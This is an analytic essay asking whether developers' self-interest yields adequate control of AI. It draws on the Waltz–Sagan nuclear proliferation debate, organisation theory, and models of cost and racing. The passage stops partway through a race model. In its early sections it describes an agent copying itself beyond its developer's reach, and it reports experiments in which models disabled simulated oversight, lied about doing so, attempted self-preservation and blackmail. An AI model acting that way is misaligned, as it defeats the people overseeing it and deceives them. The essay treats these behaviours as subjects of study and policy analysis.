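# Does self-interest lead hostile or secretive AI developers to control their systems?

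## The question and the terms it needs

The self-interest argument is that developers will adequately control dangerous artificial intelligence because losing control of it would hurt them too. Few people who run an AI company or a military laboratory would want a machine they could not stop. The argument does not depend on developers having a conscience, so if it works at all, it should apply to a dictator as well as to a firm with an ethics board.

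Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, was a doctoral student when AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019 for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He expected the institutions that build AI to take care, since they would lose as much as anyone if humanity died out. He thought the usual comparison with nuclear deterrence was off for the same reason. A nuclear threat depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe on that scale would also destroy whoever caused it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) noted that everyone who helps to make a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to keep it from getting out. He raised the point as an objection to his own worries about AI, then gave several reasons why it might not be enough.

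If the argument holds, the developers with the worst intentions are at least no worse than others at preventing loss of control. People would still have to fear what these developers might do with a working system, but not that they would lose control of it. This matters to a government deciding how much to worry about a rival's hidden AI project, or whether the time its own laboratories spend on precautions simply gives the lead to someone who will take none.

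### Loss of control and control measures

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) run experiments on rented computers. The agent copies itself to machines the company doesn't know about. When the company notices and closes its rental account, the copies keep running. This is loss of control, which means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop or correct it. Control measures are everything a developer does to keep a system within the limits the developer sets. Here they would include how the company trained the agent, the tests it ran before granting access, the logs it kept for staff to review, the limits on which machines the agent could reach, and the ability to switch the agent off.

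Engineers have long used "control" in a more ordinary sense, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as managing a running system, often through feedback, so that it does what its operators want despite disturbances. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way. An AI system may also work against the controls itself. The same document lists behaviours that researchers have seen in controlled experiments, including systems trying to preserve themselves, copy themselves elsewhere and use blackmail. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

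Misbehaving systems can be out of control to different degrees. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scale based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A "deviation" is low on both. Loss of control is "bounded" if it does serious harm that people can still stop, and "strict" if they can hardly stop that harm at all.

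The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a real case from near the bottom of the scale. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI risk, reports that xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had adjusted the standing instructions without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. xAI could still take Grok offline, so this was far from the runaway agent, but Musk had every reason to want Grok to behave differently and could not easily make it do so.

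Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They also distinguish a "passive" form, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens. The self-interest argument is mostly about the active form, where at some point a developer could have tested more or waited. Experts disagree about how likely the severe cases are, and some consider them implausible. The argument can be examined without settling that disagreement, because it is about what developers will do if the danger is real.

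### Hostile, secretive and reckless developers

People who worry about "bad actors" in AI tend to conflate three kinds of developer. A hostile developer intends to use AI against others. A secretive developer hides its work from outsiders, and often from most of its own staff. A reckless developer accepts much more risk than the people exposed to that risk would. A developer can be any one of these without being the other two, as some hypothetical cases show.

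A developer can be hostile, secretive or reckless without being either of the other two. A defence ministry might announce that it is building an AI system to blind an enemy's radar in wartime, publish its testing rules, let allied inspectors in, and hold the system back for two years because of a fault. It would be hostile, but open and careful. A drug company that only wants to sell medicines might hide its chemistry model from competitors and nearly all its employees because the model is very valuable, while the few people who work on it test it patiently. It would be secretive, but neither hostile nor reckless. A charity that wants to cure malaria might publish all its code, and would be reckless despite its openness and good intentions if it gave its AI agent free access to a hospital network after one weekend of testing because the founder felt sure that all was well.

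Real developers can be two of these things or all three. Secrecy may well make recklessness easier, but that is a causal claim that needs evidence, because it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

Recklessness also has more than one source. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives two reasons why an operator might deliberately release a self-preserving AI system. The operator may not understand how large the risk is, or may understand it and judge the economic or malicious gain to be worth it, "according to their own personal calculus". Better information might deter the first kind of operator but not the second. A few people might even want an AI that nobody controls. Bengio and colleagues mention malice and the belief that less human control over AI would be good, but stress that it is uncertain whether such people are common or could get their way. The self-interest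 argument fails for them because they want the loss of control that is supposed to frighten them.

### Whose self-interest?

When people say of a developer that "it would hurt them too", "them" can mean a leader, the staff, an organisation or a state, and their interests can differ.

The leader could lose his life and his position. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to takeover by an algorithm. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press, but where one man holds all the power, it would need to manipulate only him. If Harari is right, an autocrat has a stronger personal reason than most leaders to keep AI under tight control. But an autocrat who expects a rival to depose him next year may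 care little about a danger that is ten years away.

Staff often work closest to the danger but have the least say in how it is handled. An engineer who reports a fault might lose her job right away, while the chance that her report saves her own life is remote, so fear alone does not determine what she does. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) recounts how a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry that September, saying that the people building the technology privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that description of his colleagues is accurate, many of them kept working on something they thought might kill them, and each could reason that one resignation would change nothing.

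An organisation can lose money, customers and its legal existence, which gives it a real reason to be careful. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose, so a firm that expects to fail unless it ships its product this year risks little more, as a firm, by shipping something dangerous.

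The physicist Max Tegmark applies the self-interest argument to states in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He says the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AI of human-level generality even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". He has a point, but "control" can mean control over what a model says or over what it does. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that the Chinese authorities treat ideological control and the security of the regime as core parts of "AI safety", and that the law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A model could pass every test of what it says about Tiananmen Square and still copy itself to another machine, so a ruler who cares intensely about controlling AI can still spend money on the wrong problem.

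Leaders' public statements do little to resolve this. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, at talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control and President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Both positions are compatible with a state acting in its own interest, and they don't show how much testing either country's laboratories do.

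### Some control, or enough

Self-interest very likely produces some control, because an AI system that ignores its instructions is of little use to anyone. Carlsmith points out, for example, that house-cleaning robots that kill people's cats would not sell. The important question is whether self-interest produces adequate control, meaning enough to reduce the risk to the level someone would choose if they counted everyone's losses and not only the developer's.

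Suppose an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $99 billion, and a monitoring system would lower the chance of the accident by one in a thousand. That reduction is worth $1 million to the developer (a thousandth of its own loss) and $100 million to society as a whole, including the developer. If the monitoring costs half a million dollars, the developer buys it out of self-interest. If it costs $10 million, the developer declines, even though the monitoring is worth ten times that to society. Economists call harm to people other than the decision-maker an externality, and here it accounts for 99 per cent of the damage.

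Even the risk of extinction doesn't quite close the gap, although the developer would lose everything along with the rest of us. Imagine a leader who would accept a 1 per cent chance of his own death in exchange for unrivalled power. People have taken worse odds for less, and Carlsmith observes that many have risked their lives for power, glory, an ideology or a scientific discovery. When the danger is an AI that would kill everyone, this leader imposes the same 1 per cent risk on some eight billion people, which comes to 80 million deaths in expectation. His loss would be as bad as theirs, as Shah said, but hardly any of them would share in his gain. So a leader can fear his own system, spend heavily on controlling it, and still be reckless.

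### The four conditions

For the self-interest argument to deliver adequate control, four things have to be true:

1. The danger reaches the people who decide.
2. Those people know of it.
3. Control is worth its cost to them, including what it costs them against rivals.
4. The organisation carries out the decision.

The first condition is easiest to meet for strict loss of control on a world scale, which harms everyone, and much harder to meet for bounded loss of control. An AI system that wrecks a foreign country's banks, or that does its damage after the leader has retired, may never affect the person who approved it. Carlsmith makes the related point that each decision to deploy a system might add only a little to the total risk, so no single developer has much reason to hold back even as the risks from many developers add up.

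Developers also have to notice a danger before self-interest can lead them to control it. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shah expected developers to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. He granted that a capable system might behave well until it had the power to succeed at behaving badly, and that safety techniques would have to withstand this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety. Laboratory workers handling a deadly virus know that it is deadly, but the builders of an AI system may sincerely disagree about whether it is dangerous, and those most confident of its safety may be in charge.

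Time may be the largest sacrifice a developer makes to control its system. A competitor can pull ahead during the months a developer spends on safety, and Carlsmith describes how one developer's shortcut can push the next into a bigger one. Shah argued in 2019 that even if the United States and China both believed that the winner would take everything, extinction would still be worse than losing, so they would behave significantly less riskily than the talk of a race suggests. That seems right, but a developer could take less risk than one racing blindly and still fall far short of adequate control.

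Carlsmith's framework leaves out the fourth condition because, for simplicity, he treats the decision-makers as unified. In a real organisation, a director can order a halt to unsafe work while the managers below him, who have a deadline to meet, report that everything is fine. Much depends on safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people report dangers, stop work and follow precautions. In a secret organisation, much also depends on compartmentalisation, the practice of giving each worker only the information needed for their task. This protects secrets, but it can also prevent the person who could recognise a danger from seeing the evidence of it.

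### Why look at secret weapons programmes?

Severe loss of control over AI has left no long record to study, but secret biological and nuclear weapons programmes have. They are a good test because the self-interest argument makes a clear prediction about them. Their purpose was to harm others and they hid what they did, yet a leak of anthrax or an accident with plutonium would strike their own workers and their own towns first. If self-interest were enough, these programmes should have been very good at containment, which means keeping a dangerous substance inside the place meant to hold it, by physical barriers such as sealed rooms and filtered air and by the procedures that go with them. (For an AI system the counterpart is limiting which computers, networks and accounts it can reach.)

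We can use the record to check each condition: whether the danger reached the leaders, what they knew, what they were willing to give up and whether anyone obeyed. Carlsmith remarks in passing that the safety record of the highest-security biological laboratories, nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons facilities seems "very far from comforting", but he does not go through the cases. The comparison has limits, most obviously that an AI system might try to deceive its developers, which a pathogen cannot do. Scholars of nuclear weapons were arguing over self-interest well before AI developers were. Most famously, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether fear of disaster would make new nuclear states careful.

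## Why some expect self-interest to be enough, and the nuclear debate about it

Kenneth Waltz, already one of the best-known theorists of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the slow spread of the bomb to more countries would probably make war less likely. Most people found this position alarming. His paper is mostly about deterrence, which means stopping an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. But a bomb that its owner can't control is a poor deterrent and a danger to the owner, so Waltz also had to explain why new nuclear states would look after their weapons. He did this by working out the self-interest argument in some detail.

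### Waltz's case

Waltz reasons from the situation all states share, whatever their leaders are like. No world government protects them, so each has to provide for its own security, and a leader who gets this badly wrong may have no country left. Waltz thought that leaders take more care when a mistake would do more harm. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with little information because they expected to beat Russia easily. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev saw that they could lose everything, and both became very cautious.

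This sort of caution takes little skill at calculation. Before a conventional war, leaders have to guess how the battles will go and which allies will hold firm, and many have guessed wrong. Such errors hardly matter in a nuclear war, because a leader who expects to lose two cities, when the true number is ten, would still find the loss unacceptable. Rulers need only be "sensitive to costs", as the political scientist Shai Feldman put it. Waltz applied this to Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom people often cited as too irrational to be trusted with a bomb. Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he quickly stopped goading Britain when it looked as if Britain might send troops. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule", Waltz wrote. He saw no reason why leaders of new nuclear states should care less about self-destruction than anyone else,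 and he suspected Western writers who thought otherwise of looking down on them.

He then argued that a state that wants the bomb for its own safety will also want to control it, because the weapon's value depends partly on control. A deterrent works only if some of it can survive an attack, its owner doesn't have to fire it early on what may be a false alarm, and nobody can set it off by accident or without permission.

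Waltz also did not think this would be hard to achieve. He argued that nuclear weapons are fairly small and easy to hide, and that a minor power might need only ten real ones and ten dummies. A country that can build them must have well-trained scientists and engineers, and one that buys them would have to hire technicians. The most unstable governments, which people would trust least with a bomb, are also the least likely to sustain a programme that takes many years to produce results. Every existing nuclear state had kept control of its weapons while they were still crude, often when relations with its rivals were at their worst. Waltz wrote that the newcomers, too, "have every incentive" to take good care of theirs.

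He held to the general view. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, still called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

If Waltz is right, nuclear weapons come close to meeting the four conditions for self-interest to work. Retaliation would endanger the leaders themselves, probably within hours, and they would almost certainly know this. A careful state would lose little ground to a careless one, because a few hidden weapons deter about as well as thousands do. Waltz says much less about whether the organisation would carry out what its leaders wanted, and he mostly treats the state as if it were one person.

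Waltz also set a lower standard than adequate control. He granted that somebody might use nuclear weapons one day, but said the world would not end if weak states did. If one side in a civil war fired a warhead at the other, he thought it would be a tragedy for that nation but not for the rest of the world. That may be a reasonable standard for someone mainly concerned with war between the great powers, but adequate control has to be judged by everyone's losses, including those in the city that was hit.

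### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, answered in a 1994 article, and he and Waltz then presented their cases in a book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. In his chapter of the revised edition, Sagan (2003) accepts that leaders mean to behave rationally and want to avoid disaster. But he objects that large organisations, mainly armed forces, look after the weapons for them, and these organisations have habits and interests of their own. He draws on organisation theory, the study of how bodies such as firms, hospitals and armies actually reach and carry out decisions.

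One of its findings is that organisations have only limited, or "bounded", rationality. They can't examine every option, so their members follow routines, settle for the first plan that seems good enough, and look for trouble where they have found it before. Sagan's most vivid example is the Egyptian air force in June 1967, which had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel's. Egypt's leaders also had every incentive to protect those planes, but their commanders expected any attack to come at dawn, so they kept interceptors in the air each morning only until 7:30. The Israelis had noticed this and attacked at 7:45, when the planes had landed to refuel and the crews were at breakfast. They destroyed nearly all of the force within hours.

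Organisations also contain people who want different things, and those responsible for security may have other priorities. The United States needed a secure arsenal, and missiles on submarines have long been the part of it that an enemy would find hardest to destroy. But in the early 1950s, senior US Navy officers feared that the missiles would take money from more traditional programmes. Even the submariners were unenthusiastic, since they thought submarines were for sinking ships. The programme went ahead only after its few supporters inside the navy got the backing of a committee of civilian outsiders.

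Blame makes this worse. After an accident, the people in charge have good reason to fault a junior operator, because it clears them and because sacking someone is usually cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this and keep quiet about their mistakes when they can. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out. The leaders then could not correct the problem, however much they feared an unauthorised launch, because they did not know about it.

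Sagan also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* argues that a system with two features will have a serious accident sooner or later, however well people run it. The first is high "interactive complexity", which means that the system's parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. The second is "tight coupling", which means that its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Nuclear arsenals that are ready to fire at short notice have both features.

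Backups are an obvious remedy, but they add complexity and can create new dangers, as they did at the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If contact with the radar failed, commanders would not know whether the link had broken or a Soviet attack had begun, so they put sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted its own check and kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead. If the plane had crashed and one of its weapons had gone off, the sensors would have falsely indicated a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at the command's headquarters had imagined this. After several bomber crashes, civilian officials ended the routine flights with nuclear weapons in 1968, but Strategic Air Command kept planning to send armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

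Sagan takes most of his cases from the United States, partly because they are the best documented. He also thinks America should be a hard case for his theory, since it has a very professional military under firm civilian control. If the problems turn up there, they should be worse elsewhere. This seems fair, although a follower of Waltz can count each near miss as a success, since none led to a nuclear explosion or a war. The cases do show that strong incentives for leaders did not prevent some very careless practices below them.

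Sagan's main charge is that Waltz confuses what rational states should do with what real states will do. Waltz thought that both superpowers had built far more nuclear weapons than they needed, and blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan replies that if states can waste billions on unnecessary weapons because of fuzzy thinking, they can also neglect necessary precautions for the same reason.

### Five reasons to worry about newcomers

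Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should find control harder than the old ones did. Sagan gives five reasons:

1. Some are too poor or too badly organised to make safe weapons. Inspectors who studied Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War found it so unstable that one of them thought a rifle bullet could set it off.
2. Most develop their weapons secretly, which keeps critics away and prevents full-scale tests. South African engineers who examined their country's first, untested device judged that the design could not meet the safety specifications they were then drawing up.
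3. They tend to border their enemies, so they have little time to check a warning. The Americans and Soviets had many hours at the start of the Cold War and about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and only in the 1970s, with missile submarines off their coasts, did this fall below ten.
4. A leader who fears that a surprise attack will kill him may give his officers permission to fire in advance, as Saddam Hussein did with chemical and biological weapons during the Gulf War.
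5. Many are politically unstable, and unrest makes people do dangerous things. In 1992 a programmer at a nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems, and investigators concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety. Sagan also cites China's test flight of a missile with a live nuclear warhead during the Cultural Revolution.

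These reasons are not equally strong. The Lithuanian case is about a power plant, and a dishonest programmer could turn up in a stable country too. Advance permission to fire may not be unique to new nuclear states either. In *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), Narang argues that all nuclear states hand over the ability to use their weapons at some point as a crisis deepens. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports Waltz's more optimistic argument that Saddam showed an instinct for self-preservation by not firing lethal warheads at Israel. That is evidence about Saddam, but his officers could have fired in response to a false report even if he hadn't changed his mind.

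The point about secrecy matters most for AI because it applies to any secretive developer, rich or poor. Sagan thinks that when a programme isolates parts of its work from each other and the public cannot debate it, nobody monitors safety thoroughly or challenges narrow bureaucratic interests. A secretive developer could want safety as much as an open one and still have fewer people able to notice that it was missing.

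### Seng, Karl and Feaver

Jordan Seng's 1997 article *Less is More* took up Waltz's idea that a small arsenal is easier to control than a large one. A state with ten weapons needs few people to guard them, and if it protects them by hiding them, it doesn't have to be ready to launch within minutes. This reduces the complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow. Sagan partly agrees. He says that the safety problems of new nuclear states will stay largely dormant as long as they don't deploy fully assembled weapons. He even recommends that the United States and Russia become more like the newcomers, with small arsenals, warheads stored away from the missiles, and civilians in charge of them. But he worries about what will happen when the newcomers start to imitate the superpowers.

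David Karl (1996) tried to settle the dispute in *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?* by testing the rival theories on two pairs of hostile neighbours: the Soviet Union and China, and India and Pakistan. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought several times along the Ussuri River, when both countries already had the bomb. Karl thought this should have been an easy case for the pessimists, and that the Indian subcontinent was about the least likely place for the optimists to be right. Yet neither rivalry had led to full-scale war between nuclear powers. In Sagan's account of the 1969 crisis, the Soviet military practised bombing targets that looked like Chinese nuclear sites, but the political leadership did not approve the attack, at least partly because the Americans had put their nuclear forces on alert. Waltz's theory correctly predicts that the crisis would not become a full-scale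 war, but Sagan's explains more of the events that led to that outcome.

Peter Feaver sided with Sagan but made a more modest claim. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, quotes his remark that a theory which correctly predicted peace 99.5 per cent of the time would belong in the "social science hall of fame" and still leave the spread of nuclear weapons a serious danger. If that figure applied to each crisis between nuclear states, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would be about 90 per cent over twenty crises and about 61 per cent over a hundred. Even if one crisis in twenty ended in nuclear war, there would be roughly a 36 per cent chance of getting through the first twenty without one. A short run of successes therefore can't show whether the danger is negligible or merely small. There was even less evidence on how new nuclear states controlled their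 weapons. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) describes how little data Feaver had when he began to study the subject in 1992.

Michael Krepon (*Kenneth Waltz*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009) called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a little harsh on Waltz, who allowed for exceptions, but it describes well the problem facing a government that relies on his theory.

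### The record since

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no nuclear state has had an accidental nuclear explosion. Waltz can claim considerable credit for predicting this. But in 1999 India and Pakistan, both nuclear states, fought around Kargil in Kashmir, and at least 1,000 people died, so his followers were wrong to say that nuclear states never fight each other. Knopf describes how each side came to think that nuclear deterrence made smaller attacks safe, because the enemy would be afraid to escalate. Waltz later accepted that nuclear states may fight limited wars, and argued that fear of the bomb would keep those wars limited.

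Most of this record is about deliberate war, though. A leader can hold back from attacking a nuclear-armed neighbour simply by deciding to. Keeping a weapon from going off by mistake requires thousands of people to do their jobs properly for decades, and a leader's fear affects their work much less directly. The peace between nuclear states is therefore better evidence that fear deters leaders than that it keeps their organisations careful.

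Waltz thought new nuclear states would take care because they would not want to risk retaliation if a warhead accidentally hit another country. A very similar accident happened on 9 March 2022, when India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reports that it landed about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, without hurting anyone. The missile was not armed, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan* says that both governments projected calm. Pakistan did not fire back, but asked for an explanation and a joint investigation.

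Waltz could fairly cite that restraint. The missile was also conventional, and India may guard its nuclear weapons much more strictly. But India had as strong an incentive as any state could have to avoid firing missiles into a nuclear-armed rival, and it still fired one.

India's response looks much like the politics of blame that Sagan describes. The government took two days to acknowledge the launch, which it attributed to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Its formal inquiry later held three officers primarily responsible for departing from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them. The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'* asked why the first statement had mentioned a malfunction if the real cause was a breach of procedure, or whether the two were connected. The officers may well have been at fault, but dismissing them does not explain how three people could bypass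 the safeguards on such a missile, and it gives others a reason not to report their own mistakes.

### The same argument about AI

Rohin Shah's view that AI developers would lose as much as anyone from human extinction resembles Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons, except that Waltz's leaders fear enemy retaliation after a mistake, while Shah's developers fear the AI system itself. Because the system is the threat, it would almost certainly endanger the decision-makers too, at least in the worst cases. Shah's argument also assumes that they would recognise the danger in time and think caution worth losing ground in a race. Like Waltz, he says less about whether subordinates would do what their leaders wanted.

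A blunter version of the argument is that nobody would build what they cannot control. Max Tegmark's remark that the Chinese government wants to stay in control comes close to this. A government certain that a system would escape might well refuse to build it, but a developer is more likely to face a disputed estimate and a colleague who says the problem is nearly solved. The argument therefore depends heavily on developers knowing the danger before they build. It also assumes that no prize would be large enough to make them take the chance.

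The most obvious candidate for the argument's frightened leader is the dictator Yuval Noah Harari describes, whom an AI could manipulate without winning over anyone else. But Harari doesn't assume that dictators will see the danger. In his book *Nexus*, he writes that dictators are probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI, and that an AI would find it easier to win a paranoid ruler's trust than to break out of a laboratory. In remarks recorded in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he says that the only thing still missing for such a takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up.

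Harari therefore supports one condition of the self-interest argument but casts doubt on another. A dictator is more surely in danger than most leaders, but he may not know it. A ruler who suspects all his ministers might even find an AI attractive because it seems to have no ambitions. Waltz's leaders did not face this temptation, since a nuclear weapon cannot persuade its owner that it is safe.

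*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies nuclear thinking to AI most directly. Hendrycks directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that loses control of a very powerful AI endangers every other state, so all states share an interest in preventing this and in how careful their rivals are.

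They do not trust that shared interest to restrain the state building the AI. They worry especially about handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, with each generation designing the next. They think a state that did this at full speed would very probably lose control, but that the chance of overtaking its rivals would still tempt it. They warn that officials in an AI race could come to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. They compare this with the American atomic bomb project, whose scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. A 10 per cent risk would be more than thirty thousand times Compton's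 limit.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that fear of sabotage by rivals would restrain states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state races for dominance, the others have reason to sabotage its project whether they expect it to fail or succeed, because an AI out of control would threaten them and so would one under their rival's control. The proposal is meant to support the self-interest argument where competition weakens it most. Sabotage would make leaders face the consequences of recklessness long before any AI escaped, and it would give them less reason to race, because a state gains little from a lead that its enemies will destroy.

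The scheme requires rivals to know what a state is building and be able to stop it. Leaders on both sides also have to read each other's threats correctly, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want clear rules of escalation and dangerous AI kept out of the hands of irrational actors. As in Waltz's argument, leaders also need other people to carry out their decisions. A director who slows down for fear of sabotage, for example, still depends on his staff to do the testing.

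The threat of sabotage could also push developers into hiding. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Waltz predicted that Arab states trying to build nuclear weapons would become even more secretive. A state that expects sabotage of its AI project has the same reason to conceal it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can penetrate such projects, that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But satellite images won't show whether the people inside a data centre have tested their system properly, or whether their managers would listen if it failed.

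## How much control a self-interested developer would buy, alone and against rivals

Kenneth Waltz and Rohin Shah both reason from what leaders stand to lose. The prospect of a large loss gives a leader a reason to control his systems, but how much control he seeks also depends on what he must give up for each further precaution and on what his rivals do. Economists and game theorists have modeled this choice. Nobody has measured most of the models' inputs, so the models are better at showing what makes a developer more or less careful than at predicting the risk of any real project.

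### One developer with no rivals

Suppose that only one company is building a powerful AI system. With no control measures at all, the chance of a disastrous loss of control is p0. Each unit of effort s cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, so that

p(s) = p0·e^(−as),

where a stands for how well control measures work. Effort costs k per unit. The company also has a counted loss, L, which is the part of the damage that it weighs in its decision and may be much smaller than the damage to everyone. It wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

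p0·e^(−as)·L + k·s.

At any point, further effort costs k per unit and lowers the expected loss by a·p(s)·L per unit. It pays to go on while the saving exceeds the cost, so the company stops when a·p(s)·L = k. The risk left at that point is

p* = k/(aL).

To illustrate with invented numbers, let p0 = 0.2, a = 10 and k = 1, with money in billions of dollars. A company that counts only its own loss of $5 billion spends about $230 million on control, stopping when the risk falls to 2 per cent. If it counted everyone's loss of $500 billion, it would spend about $690 million and stop at 0.02 per cent. Saving the $460 million difference raises the world's expected loss by $9.9 billion.

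The risk at which a company stops does not depend on the starting risk, p0. A company whose system began with a 50 per cent risk would also stop at 2 per cent, after spending more. The self-interest argument is strongest here, because greater danger leads to greater effort. In the example, self-interest removes nine tenths of the risk, but what remains is still a hundred times too high.

All this assumes that control measures work. If they worked a tenth as well (a = 1), the formula would give the first company a risk of 20 per cent, the same as it started with, so it would buy no control. Its only remaining precaution would be not to build the system.

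### What makes a developer count less

The simplest reason for a developer to count less of the loss is that its director doubts the warnings. A director who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the warnings are right will count a loss of 5 as 0.5. At that level, the company in the example buys no control, and if the warnings are right, it runs the full 20 per cent risk.

Intelligent people can share this kind of disbelief. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere depended on the calculation behind it being right. The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision "pure fantasy", because what mattered was the chance that the physicists had picked the wrong model. He points out that an early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

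A leader with a short horizon also counts less of the loss, since he may expect to be retired or dead before the damage arrives. He may hurry too, if he hopes to live to see the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that an AI far more capable than humans could bring medicine that extends this to about 1,400 years. Launching such a system at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

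That comparison is between launching now and never launching. If safety improves with time, people do better to wait until another year of safety work no longer makes up for the chance of dying during that year. Suppose safety work lowers the risk by a fifth every year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 40 years left should want to launch when the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent, and someone with 10 years left at about 31 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first person waits about seven years and the second about two.

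An elderly ruler could therefore choose a risk three times as high as the one that suits his people, purely out of concern for his own life. Bostrom agrees that the old and the ill should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch, though he adds that an old person may want to wait for the sake of a grandchild. The result also depends heavily on how much the ruler expects to gain, and one who expects no dramatic medical advances has much less reason to hurry. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, and counting them would bring the acceptable risk for the people below even the 10 per cent.

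The most dangerous case may be a leader who expects ruin anyway. A leader who is losing a war and expects punishment for it has a reason to fight on, because further losses can hardly make his own position worse and only victory can save him. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection", a phrase that goes back to Downs and Rocke (1994), *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Prorok (2013), in a dissertation on civil wars, argues that this applies most to leaders whom people hold responsible for the war. *Rulers and Generals* finds the same pressure on autocrats' generals, who can clear themselves after a defeat only by winning at once.

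Suppose the leader of the company above thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of losing everything this year whatever he does. He then has only a fifth as much to lose from a disaster, so his counted loss falls from 5 to 1 and he stops at a risk of 10 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay by Binder, reaches a similar result for governments. If the risk of deploying a very powerful AI falls by a tenth each year, and humanity faces a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best time to deploy is when the AI risk reaches about 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, a government that saw a 10 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would deploy when the AI risk was still close to 50 per cent.

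### A race to be first

A developer with rivals can lose to them by being careful, even if no disaster happens. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

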